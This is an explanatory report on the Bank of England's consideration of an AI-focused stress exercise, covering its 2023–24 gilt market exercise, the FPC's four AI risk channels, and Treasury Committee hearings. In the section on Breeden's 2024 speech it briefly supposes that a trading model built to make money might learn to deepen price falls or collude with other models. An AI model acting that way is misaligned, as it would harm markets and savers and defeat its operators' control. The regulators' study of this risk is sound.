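# The Bank of England's plans to stress test AI's effect on the financial sector

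## What was reported in October 2026

In October 2026 Bloomberg News reported that the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, was considering turmoil from artificial intelligence as the subject of its next system-wide exploratory scenario. In these exercises the Bank asks banks, insurers, hedge funds and other financial firms how each would respond to the same hypothetical crisis, then studies the combined effect of their responses. The Bank ran the first, on UK government and corporate bond markets, from June 2023 to November 2024, and launched the second in December 2025, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. The second exercise covers private equity (funds that buy whole companies) and private credit (funds that lend to companies directly), and is due to finish in 2027.

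Claims Journal, a US insurance trade publication, reprinted Tom Rees and Laura Noonan's story on 21 October as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Rees and Noonan relied on three unnamed people. One said that AI turmoil was among the options under discussion, another said that the Bank had made no decision about the next exercise, and the third said that there were possible subjects other than AI. Rees and Noonan quote no comment from the Bank on the plan itself.

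The main claim comes from a single anonymous source, although the remark about subjects "other than AI" implies that AI is one of them. There are decent grounds for believing the claim, since Bloomberg also had the news early last time. Its *UK Explores Private Credit Stress Tests as Bailey Warns of Risks* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Governor Andrew Bailey and Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament that the Bank was planning a system-wide exercise on private credit, which confirmed a story Bloomberg had already run. By December 2025 the Bank's stability committee had backed private markets as the subject, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025).

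When the Bank of England set out its approach to testing banks in November 2024, it named AI adoption, along with climate change and demographic change, as a risk with little precedent that an exploratory exercise might examine. In April 2026 Breeden wrote to the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the Bank's work on AI scenarios would feed into its stress testing, "including system-wide exercises" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*). The Bank could meet that commitment by making AI one part of a broader scenario, and its private markets exercise already includes a fall in AI valuations. Bloomberg's source described a further step, an exercise with AI turmoil as its subject.

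Rees and Noonan list three dangers that worry officials. Investors may have overpriced AI companies, and a crash in their shares could damage the wider economy. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, may respond to a market shock in similar ways if used for trading. The resulting herding (everyone selling at once) would make the shock worse. The newest AI models may also expose weaknesses in companies' cyber defences.

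Bailey had discussed asset prices and cyber attacks in a BBC interview on 1 October, which Dina (2026) summarised in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. He said that investors had priced every AI company as a winner and that asset prices could see "some correction" at some point. He gave the example of Netscape, which he said led internet search before Google did and no longer exists. Companies around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by early September, more than double the total for 2025. Bailey also called AI a potentially very powerful weapon in the wrong hands, because it is so good at finding flaws in software. He nevertheless thinks it could lift Britain's slow growth.

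### The Bank, its committee and the stress test

The Bank of England sets interest rates and has a legal duty to protect financial stability, which in practice means that households and businesses can keep borrowing, saving, insuring themselves and making payments when markets go wrong. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) identifies risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. The FPC publishes its assessment twice a year, most recently in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also part of the Bank, supervises individual banks and insurers.

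Both bodies use stress tests, which are exercises to work out how firms or markets would fare in a severe but plausible scenario. Bank staff write the scenario, typically as paths for variables such as share prices, unemployment and interest rates. The firms or the staff then calculate how those paths would affect balance sheets, or describe how firms would react.

Stress testing is older than the 2008 financial crisis but became important because of it. *The future of stress testing*, a 2025 speech by Nathanael Benjamin, a senior Bank of England official, described the earlier tests as partial efforts that looked at specific risks. During the crisis, regulators used the tests to find out how much banks stood to lose and how much new capital they needed. The Bank held its first public test of all the major UK banks against one common scenario in 2014. The tests helped to raise banks' capital,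 and as of 2024 the Bank had not told any participating bank since 2016 to draw up a plan for raising more.

Now that banks are safer, the Bank has become more interested in what it doesn't yet understand, some of which lies outside banks. By Benjamin's figures, non-banks such as hedge funds, insurers, pension funds and asset managers now account for around half of UK financial assets, and the Bank can learn little about how they would behave by testing only banks. Benjamin acknowledged that capital tests have limits even for banks, noting that Credit Suisse passed many of them but failed for reasons other than a shortage of capital.

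### What "severe but plausible" means

"Severe" means that the scenario is well beyond an ordinary bad year. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes what the Bank calls a tail-risk outcome for the world economy, one at the far, unlikely end of the range, and roughly as severe as the scenario in its test for large banks. Shares fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the UK economy shrinks by 4%, according to *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), a Reuters story published by the Miami Herald.

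Benjamin thinks firms should be able to get through a plausible scenario by themselves, without relying on public money as they did in 2008, but he does not expect them to withstand every conceivable shock. Insurance against the most extreme shocks would cost so much that it would choke off useful lending in normal times, an outcome he called the "stability of the graveyard". The Bank has its own tools for shocks beyond the plausible, and has been developing one that would let it lend directly to non-banks when core markets seize up.

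The Bank uses scenarios to find weaknesses and doesn't claim that they are likely. In its regular test of large banks, it makes the scenario harsher when times are good, because investors in exuberant markets tend to see the least risk just as risks are building. By that logic, a long rise in AI share prices would be a reason for a tougher scenario.

AI makes it harder to judge whether a scenario is plausible. Designers of an ordinary scenario can compare it with past recessions and crashes, though the Bank concedes that there have been few of these. Nobody has a record of a sell-off in which AI agents did much of the trading, so any estimate of its severity would be closer to an educated guess. This is one reason the subject suits an exploratory exercise better than a test used to set capital.

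### Four kinds of exercise

News reports tend to call everything the Bank does in this area a "stress test". Four different exercises bear on AI. (The Bank has others, for insurers and for central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers, as the Bank of England's *Stress testing* page explains.)

| Exercise | Who takes part | What it measures | Can a firm pass or fail? |
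|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital stress test | The largest UK banks, every other year | How far each bank's capital falls in a severe downturn, and whether it can keep lending | In effect, yes: each bank has a minimum to stay above, and the Bank expects to publish results by name |
| Desk-based analysis | Bank of England staff, using their own models, sometimes with limited input from banks | How the banking system as a whole would fare, often in more than one scenario | No: the Bank expects to publish combined results at most |
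| System-wide exercise | Banks and non-banks together | How firms would react to a shock, and whether their reactions would make it larger | No |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) | Systemically important firms, which the Bank invites in rotation and which may decline | How firms and the sector would respond to disrupted services and recover from them | No: the Bank publishes general findings |

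The bank capital stress test compares each bank's capital in a scenario with a minimum called the hurdle rate. Seven banks, which together account for 75% of lending to the UK real economy, took part in 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system*. Capital here means the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and the Bank measures it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hurdle rate is 7% and losses in the scenario take a bank from 14% to 9%, which leaves it two percentage points above the hurdle. If it fell to 6% instead, the PRA could raise the buffer of capital it expects that bank to hold, and if the bank lacked the capital to meet the increase, it might have to take action to improve its position. The Bank treats the test result as one input among several and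 doesn't use a formula to set the buffer from it.

Desk-based analysis is faster because staff can run it without waiting for banks to submit figures. The Bank used it for that reason in 2020, when the pandemic had just begun and banks had more urgent work to do. But because banks do not supply their own estimates, the analysis is less detailed, so the Bank learns less about each bank and the banks learn less about themselves.

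CORST, which the Bank called the Cyber Stress Test until 2025, focuses more on breakdowns than on financial losses. The 2022 test had firms model corrupted data in a retail payments scheme. The current test, which the Bank launched in April 2026, involves the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers, and its findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page.

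The three dangers Bloomberg reported span more than one row of this table. A collapse in AI share prices is a financial shock that Bank staff can model themselves or ask banks to model. Herding concerns the way many firms behave at once, which system-wide exercises are designed to study. Weak cyber defences fit best under CORST. Whoever designs an AI exercise will have to choose among the three or find a scenario that combines them.

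### What the Bank was considering

The October story was about the choice of a topic, not a new capital requirement, and no firm would pass or fail such an exercise. The Bank of England states that the current exercise "is not a test of the resilience of the individual firms" in it. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and private credit managers, also tells its members that the exercise does not judge their capital strength or their compliance with the rules.

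The Bank could not impose a result on some firms. PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test* reports that the Bank cannot make private equity and investment funds take part in the current exercise, because it doesn't regulate them. More than 40 firms joined anyway.

The Bank uses the results of exploratory exercises in supervision and in wider policy. After the first system-wide exercise, it recommended that firms prepare for a crisis in which they cannot get extra repo, the short-term cash they borrow against government bonds and other securities. Its 2024 approach also allows any stress test to inform capital buffers, though in practice the bank capital test is the one designed to do this.

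The Bank could separately add AI to that test. In March 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Bank would consider including an AI shock in its broader banking tests, to capture a possible surge in loan defaults by households and companies (*Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock*, 2026). Including one would affect bank capital much more directly than choosing AI as an exploratory subject.

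Bailey has argued for testing both the financial system's response to AI and AI models themselves. In an essay of 30 September 2026, he proposed rigorous tests of new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), with regulators turning the results into standards for finance over time. A system-wide exercise would instead ask financial firms what they would do, without testing the models.

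By early December 2026, the Bank had not announced a subject for its next system-wide exercise. It had decided to address part of the cyber question in its 2027 CORST, which it said in November would include threats from frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

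## How a system-wide exercise works, from the first one in 2023 and 2024

The Bank has finished only one system-wide exercise, so that exercise is the best guide to what another would involve, including one on AI. Two crises prompted it. In each, many financial firms needed cash at the same time, and their efforts to raise it disrupted markets so badly that the Bank had to step in.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors worldwide rushed to turn their assets into cash. This "dash for cash" made trading harder even in government bonds, which are normally among the easiest assets to sell. Clearing houses increased the deposits they held against their members' trades by 40% worldwide between the end of February and the middle of March, so firms needed more cash. The Bank of England (2023) explained that it and other authorities intervened because the disruption threatened to spread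 to the wider economy.

The crisis of autumn 2022 began when the UK government announced changes to tax and spending that September, and the price of long-term gilts fell faster than ever before. Many pension schemes had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more gilts than the schemes' own money would buy, so that the schemes' assets rise and fall with the value of the pensions they owe. As gilt prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral from these funds. Some could not get money from their pension schemes quickly enough and had to sell gilts, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands for collateral and more sales. The Bank of England's final report on the exercise (2024) says that LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks, at a time when average daily trading in long-term gilts was £12 billion.

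### Why a test of one firm misses the spiral

A fund might have assets of 100, of which 10 is its own capital and 90 is borrowed. It aims to hold assets worth ten times its capital. If prices fall by 2%, its assets shrink to 98 and its capital to 8, because it still owes 90. Ten times 8 is 80, so the fund has to sell assets worth 18.

If we assume, for illustration, that every 10 of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, then selling 18 lowers it by 0.9%. The fund loses about another 0.7 on the 80 it has left and has to sell about 6.5 more. The next sale is about 2, and the spiral fades out after total sales of about 28. In total, the fund loses roughly 3 of its capital, compared with 2 from the original fall in prices alone.

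One fund can survive that. But if ten identical funds own the same asset, their first sales total 180, which on the same assumption lowers the price by 9%, and each fund loses 7.2 of the 8 it had left. A regulator who tested each fund separately would have judged them all to be sound.

Foulger (2024), in *The SWES*, a speech for the Bank on the exercise's results, said that market participants can each behave rationally and still create a risk together. Central banks had tried to capture this with computer models of the whole system, but such models are poor at reproducing how firms behave under strain. Ordinary stress tests involve the firms themselves, but usually only those in one sector. The Bank designed the system-wide exercise to overcome both limits.

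### Building the scenario

The Bank launched the exercise in June 2023 with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial markets, and The Pensions Regulator. About 50 firms took part, among them Barclays, BlackRock, the hedge fund manager Citadel and the trustee of the railway workers' pension scheme. The participants accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts in 2023, and the Bank estimated that they covered over 90% of the LDI market. Staff also spoke to around 20 other firms, including rating agencies and pension consultants.

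Before writing the scenario, the Bank asked participants what they held, how sensitive those holdings were to market moves, and in what order they would raise cash in a crisis. It fed the answers into its own model to estimate how severe the effects of different shocks would be. This let staff choose a shock large enough to move a lot of cash around the system.

The Bank of England sent the scenario to firms on 10 November 2023. In it, geopolitical tensions suddenly escalate, and markets move sharply for ten business days, mostly in the first three. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022, which means gilt prices fall. Credit spreads on safer sterling corporate bonds widen by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as in 2020. A mid-sized hedge fund defaults, rating agencies downgrade the UK, and sovereign wealth funds announce that they will cut their holdings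 of rich countries' government debt.

The Bank had in effect combined the worst of both crises in one fortnight. It gave firms daily paths for about 40 market variables and a narrative that left them unsure what would come next. The Bank told firms not to assume any extraordinary rescue by the authorities (*Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2023). This matters because a firm that expects the central bank to step in has less reason to sell.

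### Two rounds of questions

In the first round, each non-bank started from its actual positions on 31 October 2023 and worked out, day by day, how the shock would affect it, how it would respond, and why. Banks said how much they would lend to their non-bank clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. Participants also estimated how much collateral they would have to hand over to each other.

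Staff reviewed each firm's answers, corrected discrepancies, and added up the results by sector. They then scaled up the totals to allow for firms outside the exercise. This took some judgement, especially for the many pension schemes that had not taken part. The Bank estimated those schemes' likely reactions from regulators' data and conversations with the industry.

The Bank also compared the answers with each other. If a fund planned to get through the crisis by borrowing from its bank, but the bank planned to refuse, the fund's plan would fail, and neither could have discovered this alone.

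One round would have covered only the first step of the spiral, because firms were responding to prices the Bank had fixed in advance. If their combined sales would have pushed prices lower, they had based their answers on prices that were too high. The Bank published its first observations in June 2024, according to its timeline, and then ran a second round. Staff met participants, told them what the combined answers implied, and changed the scenario to match, with wider credit spreads, tighter repo conditions and scarcer hedging contracts. They then asked firms what they would do differently.

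Some answers did change. Most banks said they would cut the amount of corporate bonds they were willing to take on by at least 20%. A few would have taken the same amount or more, so the total fell only slightly, but the market came to depend even more on the three largest buyers. Most sellers, however, still wanted to sell at the lower prices.

### What the firms said they would do

Non-banks would have had to meet about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for collateral from the banks and clearing houses on the other side of their trades. Pension schemes, LDI funds and insurers would have faced £92 billion of these calls. Investors would also have asked to withdraw about £7 billion from funds.

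Most firms could pay. They would have met about £80 billion of the total by handing over securities they already held, mainly gilts, and much of the rest by withdrawing from money market funds. These funds invest in very short-term assets, and many firms use them to store cash. LDI funds in particular had much larger reserves than in 2022, because regulators had since told them to hold enough to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points.

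The bigger problem came when firms tried to refill those reserves before the crisis had ended. LDI funds would have asked their pension schemes for £16.5 billion within a week or two. The firms' preparations since 2022 had made LDI funds much less likely to sell off gilts, but many of the schemes would have raised the money by selling corporate bonds and similar assets, following lists agreed in advance and paying little attention to price.

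The two bond markets fared very differently as a result:

| | Gilts | Safer sterling corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Main sellers | Pension schemes and investment funds | Pension schemes, insurers, investment funds and banks |
| Main buyers | Banks, with some hedge funds | Banks, then some insurers and pension schemes once prices had fallen further |
| Outcome | Buyers took on nearly all of the £4.7 billion that non-banks sold | About £3 billion of sales found no buyer at first, and about £2 billion still had none after the second round |

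The gilt market only just coped. The sales used up 70% of the amount that banks were willing to take on without charging more, and another £0.5 billion of sales of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest, a small amount compared with the £38 billion of 2022. Some banks also happened to want gilts for their own trading books at the time. The Bank of England judged that the market would probably have deteriorated further if those banks had started from different positions.

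In corporate bonds, the Bank expected a "jump to illiquidity", meaning that trading would suddenly dry up because sellers would arrive much faster than buyers. Banks would have taken on only about £4 billion of the bonds, and five banks would have provided 85% of that. Other investors were interested in buying at low prices but would have needed weeks or months to do so. Some had outside managers without the authority to act, some needed to borrow first, and others wanted time to check that the bonds were underpriced.

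Firms' reactions made the shock worse, but the Bank did not find that they set off a full spiral of selling. Falling corporate bond prices would have caused losses, but not the large new demands for cash that falling gilt prices created in 2022.

The widest gap between what funds expected and what banks would have done was in repo. In a repo, a fund might give its bank gilts worth 100 and receive 98 in cash. The difference of 2, called the haircut, protects the bank if the fund fails. Nearly all the participating clients could have renewed their existing repo, although many banks would have raised the haircut, often doubling it. But banks would have given extra repo to fewer than 20% of the client entities in the exercise. More than half of the fund managers had counted extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent needs. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no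 participating bank would have provided it.

The banks had money to lend, and some would have borrowed a total of £20 billion from the Bank of England's lending facilities. They held back from lending to clients because they worried about which one might fail next, particularly after the hedge fund default in the scenario. A central bank cannot fully solve that problem by lending more to banks.

Firms also misjudged clearing houses. Banks that belonged to one overestimated how much their initial margin (the deposit against possible future losses) would rise, with a median estimate nine times the clearing house's own. The clearing houses' models already included the crises of 2020 and 2022, so a similar shock raised margin only slightly. The banks' error was on the cautious side, but after a few calm years, the same habit of extrapolating from the last crisis could lead firms to expect too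 small a rise.

### What followed in the repo market

Bloomberg's *Non banks are underprepared for times of crisis BOE warns* (2024) reported on the day of publication that the Bank had promised measures to reduce the risks but had not detailed any new policy. The Bank was already building a facility to lend directly to non-banks, at first insurers, pension funds and LDI funds. The findings on repo strengthened the case for this facility because they suggested that money lent to banks might not reach the funds that needed it.

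The following September, the Bank of England's discussion paper *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2025) set out the two main proposals. One was to put more repo through a clearing house, so that a bank need not worry about each client. The other was a minimum haircut on repo outside the clearing house, where about half of haircuts are zero. Zero haircuts make it cheap to build up debt in good times and leave plenty of room for haircuts to jump in bad times. The Bank cited the exercise when it announced the paper, in a press release that Finextra published as *Bank of England seeks feedback on measures to boost the resilience*. Its other reasons included international recommendations on borrowing by non-banks and an earlier review by the PRA, which found that competition between banks might be keeping haircuts close to zero.

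The Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2026), a summary of 40 written responses, reports industry support for the aim but opposition to compulsory clearing. Most respondents also disliked minimum haircuts. The best argument against compulsory clearing was that it could make a cash shortage worse, because clearing houses ask for more margin when markets become volatile and cannot accept late payment. In 2022 some banks had allowed clients to pay late, which may have kept a few of those clients from defaulting.

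Breeden (2026), in *Gilt edged resilience*, replied that private lenders also raise haircuts in a crisis, and that the effect can be greatest when haircuts start near zero. She cited a Bank estimate that full clearing would have reduced dealers' exposures by 40% in the dash for cash, because they could have offset more of their lending against their borrowing. Dealers' average leverage ratio, which measures capital against total assets, would have risen by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. Breeden considers that meaningful, but such a small gain suggests that the case for clearing rests more on reducing banks' concern about lending to their clients than on freeing up capital.

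Two years after the final report, the Bank was still weighing these options. In a speech the Bank published on 30 November 2026, Matt Roberts-Sklar said the Bank would set out its preferred package in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026).

### How far to trust the answers

The Bank's findings depend on firms knowing, and honestly reporting, what they would do in a hypothetical crisis. The Bank accepts that in a real crisis, senior people at banks might be more cautious about buying bonds than their staff had said in the exercise. Firms may also want to look prudent to their regulator. The second round helped a little because the Bank could ask firms to explain answers that didn't match what they had done in 2020 or 2022.

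The exercise also included only some firms, which probably made the results look better than they should. The 50 firms were mostly large and well established, and banks said they would look after their larger and preferred clients first. Some participants thought hedge funds outside the exercise could be more vulnerable. If the big firms could not get extra repo, smaller ones would presumably have done worse.

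The Bank tested only one scenario. It lasted two weeks, too short for loan losses to build up at banks, and included no cyber attack or systems failure. Shares fell less than in the worst episodes on record, so margin calls on share trading stayed well below past peaks. The results are of little use for judging a crash centred on shares, which would have hit different firms.

People can also read too much into a result from one scenario. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Bank of England’s System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise (SWES) Tells Us* (2025), which gives the fund industry's view, takes the exercise as evidence that investment funds and money market funds neither start nor drive market-wide cash shortages. That fairly describes this scenario, but the money market funds held up partly because they had chosen to keep far more cash than the rules required, and the Bank warned that such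 caution could fade.

The results have also become dated. When the exercise began, hedge funds were lending more cash than they borrowed in the gilt repo market. By November 2024 they were net borrowers of around £50 billion, and by June 2026 of £85 billion. The Bank's final report estimated that if the same shock had struck in October 2024 and banks had cut repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds might have sold up to £5 billion more in gilts. That would have more than doubled the sales in the exercise and used up the banks' willingness to buy.

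The gilt market has so far held up better in real events. Breeden notes that it kept working after the US tariff announcements of April 2025 and after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, even as hedge funds cut their positions heavily. She thinks the first episode was a close call and that conditions could have worsened if the US had not paused the tariffs.

To keep results from going out of date, the Bank plans to build simulations that its own staff can rerun at lower cost. The *Financial Stability Report* of November 2024 records that the FPC welcomed the Bank's promise to update the findings. The Bank would reserve full exercises for subjects where the risk spans several sectors, some of the firms are at the edge of regulation, or it lacks the data to predict how firms would behave.

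## How Parliament and the Bank came to discuss AI stress tests, 2024 to mid-2026

The Bank has little data on AI trading, and Sarah Breeden suggested testing it before the first system-wide exercise had finished. In *Engaging with the machine*, a speech in Hong Kong on 31 October, Breeden (2024) proposed that stress tests could in time examine how the AI models that banks and non-banks use for trading might interact.

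Breeden wanted to understand how these models react when prices move, and whether the goals their designers give them could lead to trouble. A model built only to make money might learn to profit by worsening a fall in prices or colluding with another model, even if nobody at the firm intended it to. The results would help regulators decide where to intervene. In the 2023 exercise, the Bank asked people at each firm what they would do. The kind of test she described would presumably have to run the models themselves, or imitations of them, against each other.

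In a survey of nearly 120 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that year, only 11% used AI for algorithmic trading, and another 9% planned to within three years. The three largest providers supplied 44% of the AI models that firms got from outside, up from 18% in 2022. This concentration makes it more likely that different firms' models will share a flaw or respond to a shock in the same way. Breeden did not think the Bank needed new policy yet, but she warned that risks are hard to fix after a technology has spread through the system.

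### The FPC's four channels

Breeden also promised an assessment by the FPC. The FPC published it on 9 April 2025 in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* and identified four ways AI could threaten financial stability.

The first is through the core decisions of banks and insurers. Many lenders might build their credit models on the same open-source component, unaware that it contains an error. They would all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply. When the loans went bad, several large banks would lose money at the same time and might lend less to everyone else. The FPC compared this with the years before 2008, when many lenders mispriced the same risks.

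AI could also make financial markets less stable. If funds rely on similar models or data, they may build similar positions with borrowed money, and a shock could then set off a spiral of sales like the one in 2022. Models may also behave unpredictably in a crisis, when conditions are likely to differ from those in their training data. The Bank's contacts at trading firms and hedge funds were experimenting with models that could trade with little human involvement, but these did not yet appear to be widely used.

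A third danger is reliance on a few AI suppliers. If banks ran their customer services on models from the same few companies, the failure of one model could leave many banks unable to make urgent payments. The FPC cited as a precedent the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which interrupted some banking and payment services.

The last channel is the changing cyber threat. Large firms that use the same AI model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who found one could use it against several of them. Criminals could also tamper with the data used to train a model, or use fake video and audio to deceive staff. Firms can also use AI to detect attacks, and the FPC was unsure whether attackers or firms would gain more.

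None of the four channels covers a crash in AI share prices, which the FPC first raised as a risk in October 2025. The channels are about the financial sector's use of AI and attacks on the sector, whereas a crash could hurt a pension fund that used no AI. The FPC did mention one danger from the wider economy, that AI could ruin some companies' business models and leave them unable to repay their lenders.

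The FPC listed system-wide exercises on AI and operational tests of AI-enabled threats among the sources of information it might use in future, depending on how the risks developed. It presented them mainly as a way for the Bank to learn, whereas the Treasury Committee later wanted them for a different reason.

### Hall's evidence to MPs

The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, appeared before it on 15 October with officials from the Bank and the FCA. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP John Grady asked whether there had been any contingency planning for an AI-driven market crash. Hall replied that the Bank had run a system-wide exercise, though not on AI, and that it could "definitely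 apply an AI-driven scenario" in a future exercise once officials could devise a suitable scenario.

Hall proposed a new scenario for an existing kind of exercise. He also thought the Bank's stress tests more generally might start to include AI-based scenarios. Breeden suggested testing the trading models. The two ideas could complement each other, since a firm may not know how its own model would behave in a crisis.

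He described two ways in which AI trading could go wrong. In the first, it works too well. The firms with the best models win more and more business until most of the market depends on one type of model, which makes prices more accurate in normal times but leaves the market brittle. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a US hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia. In his view, the fund's positions were far too large to survive when prices moved away from its model's estimates of fair value, even though the model had not become wrong.

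In the other case, a model has a hidden flaw that emerges only when conditions change. A firm can look for such flaws and add a way to switch the model off. MPs also heard about adversarial tests, in which testers use AI techniques to search for situations where a model fails. But a firm that examines only its own model cannot tell whether the whole market has come to depend on similar models. That shared dependence is the stronger reason for a system-wide exercise. Hall said regulators had to monitor it and admitted that this was hard.

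Hall said the three largest providers accounted for almost 75% of the cloud services in the latest survey. He pointed out that CORST already covered the failure of a supplier. When another MP asked about the prices of AI shares, Hall called these the imminent risk and described the dangers of using AI as long-term and hypothetical.

### The charge of "wait and see"

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. The MPs thought regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and urged them to abandon a "wait and see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

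The October hearing had given the MPs some grounds for this. Hall in effect told Grady that nobody had yet run an exercise on an AI-driven crash. Tom Mutton of the Bank said only 34% of firms' managers felt they fully understood the AI models they used. David Geale of the FCA doubted that his organisation would spot a rogue piece of data in a firm's model. Instead, it would look for bad results, such as a rise in customer complaints, and expect the firm to fix them. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, had asked the witnesses whether they were waiting for something to go wrong before they acted.

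The regulators call their approach technology-agnostic. They hold firms to the same standards whatever technology the firms use, so that the rules do not go out of date each time the technology changes. Hall told MPs that this did not mean ignoring AI, and that the FPC could support AI-specific measures if it found a specific need.

The Committee recommended that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to help firms prepare for market shocks driven by AI. The MPs also wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand it. They asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same date, which would let regulators oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. The regime had begun more than a year earlier, but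 the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

### The official replies

In a letter to Hillier dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" description. Much of the letter lists what the Bank had already done. It had issued principles in 2023 on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI models, and planned to build on them in 2026. It had set up a consortium with the FCA and industry to study issues such as reliance on a few suppliers and how AI could speed up contagion in markets. A fourth survey of firms' use of AI was due that year, and the FPC had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

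Breeden also summarised the FPC's latest view that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in ways that put the whole system at risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps quickly. She treated investment in AI as a separate concern. Technology companies were borrowing more to pay for AI infrastructure. Fears that AI would disrupt software companies had also contributed to falls in their share prices and to worries about private loans to them.

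On the recommendation itself, Breeden agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis were valuable, particularly because the future of AI was so uncertain. She then described three strands of work:

- The Bank was developing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets. These would feed into its wider stress testing, including system-wide exercises.
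- It was working to include AI in various cyber and operational tests of the financial sector.
- With authorities abroad, it was developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse. This work could also explore remedies, such as designing agents' goals to take account of the public interest.

She did not promise a dedicated AI stress test or give a date by which firms would face an AI scenario.

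The Committee published the letter on 16 April, with replies from the FCA and the Treasury. All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label and said existing rules applied to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

The FCA emphasised its work with firms, including a "supercharged sandbox" where they can experiment with AI using data and computing power the FCA provides. It was also reviewing how AI would affect retail financial services into the 2030s and exploring what more it could do about AI-enabled cyber attacks. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) lists no plan for a stress test among the FCA's main points, although the Committee had addressed that recommendation to both the FCA and the Bank.

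The Treasury agreed that AI offered large benefits but brought risks that needed managing. It was gathering evidence on which suppliers to designate and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. This was closer to what the Committee had asked for than anything in the replies on stress testing, but the Treasury did not commit to designating the major AI companies.

### How far the Bank met the recommendation

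The Committee wanted tests that would prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI, but the letter did not commit the Bank to having any bank or hedge fund work through its own response to an AI-driven crash. The simulations of trading agents come closest in subject, but Breeden described them as research with other authorities and gave firms no part in them. Firms do take part in cyber tests, but these deal only indirectly with market shocks. The economic scenarios could be used in a later stress test of firms, but she did not say which one.

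The Bank had a reasonable case for holding back. If few firms had trading agents, it would have collected mostly guesses in an exercise on how those agents would behave. Simulations are a sensible place to start because they can help the Bank decide what a plausible scenario looks like before it asks dozens of firms to spend months on one.

But simulations cannot give firms the practice that the Committee had in mind. In the first system-wide exercise, some fund managers had counted on extra repo that banks would mostly refuse. They could not have learned this from a model run by Bank staff. Breeden warned in 2024 that risks are hard to fix once a technology has spread, which is also an argument for involving firms early.

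The "wait and see" charge was too harsh if it meant that the Bank was doing nothing. Still, much of what Breeden listed was monitoring and discussion, and she said the Bank would act "when justified", which left the timing entirely to the Bank. In its reply, the Bank accepted stress testing as a method and had started the groundwork, but it did not agree to run the recommended test.

### The hearing of July 2026

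AI had become a more urgent subject by the time Bailey appeared before the Committee on 14 July. In April, the US AI company Anthropic had revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Bobby Dean told Bailey that critics would say "I told you so" and asked what the Bank had failed to foresee. Bailey answered that the speed of progress had surprised the AI companies too.

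Dean then asked whether Bailey still believed that existing, technology-agnostic rules were enough. Bailey did not answer yes or no, but separated the cyber threat from banks' own use of AI. On banks' use of AI, he called the Committee's report "very helpful and very good", a warmer response than Breeden's letter. He thought trading by AI agents was still "more talk than actuality".

Bailey saw legal liability as one obstacle to letting AI agents trade. A person who exceeds their instructions while acting for a bank can be held responsible. An AI agent is not a legal person, so Bailey thought the bank would probably be liable for whatever its agent did, though he stressed that he was not a lawyer. Banks would need to think hard about that before letting agents trade. If he is right, liability may slow the spread of trading agents and give the Bank more time to prepare a test.

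Work on critical third parties had progressed further, with four companies now due to come under the regime. Dean questioned whether the Bank had the expertise to understand the companies' systems. Nathanael Benjamin replied that the PRA had whole divisions of specialists in operational resilience.

Nobody at the hearing asked whether the Bank would run the AI-specific stress test that the Committee had recommended six months earlier. But when asked about an AI bubble, Bailey said that the Bank had run a stress exercise on that question and that it had shown weaker UK growth.

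## The private markets exercise and its AI element, from December 2025

When Bailey spoke to MPs that July, the 46 financial institutions in the private markets exercise were already working through another Bank scenario that included AI.

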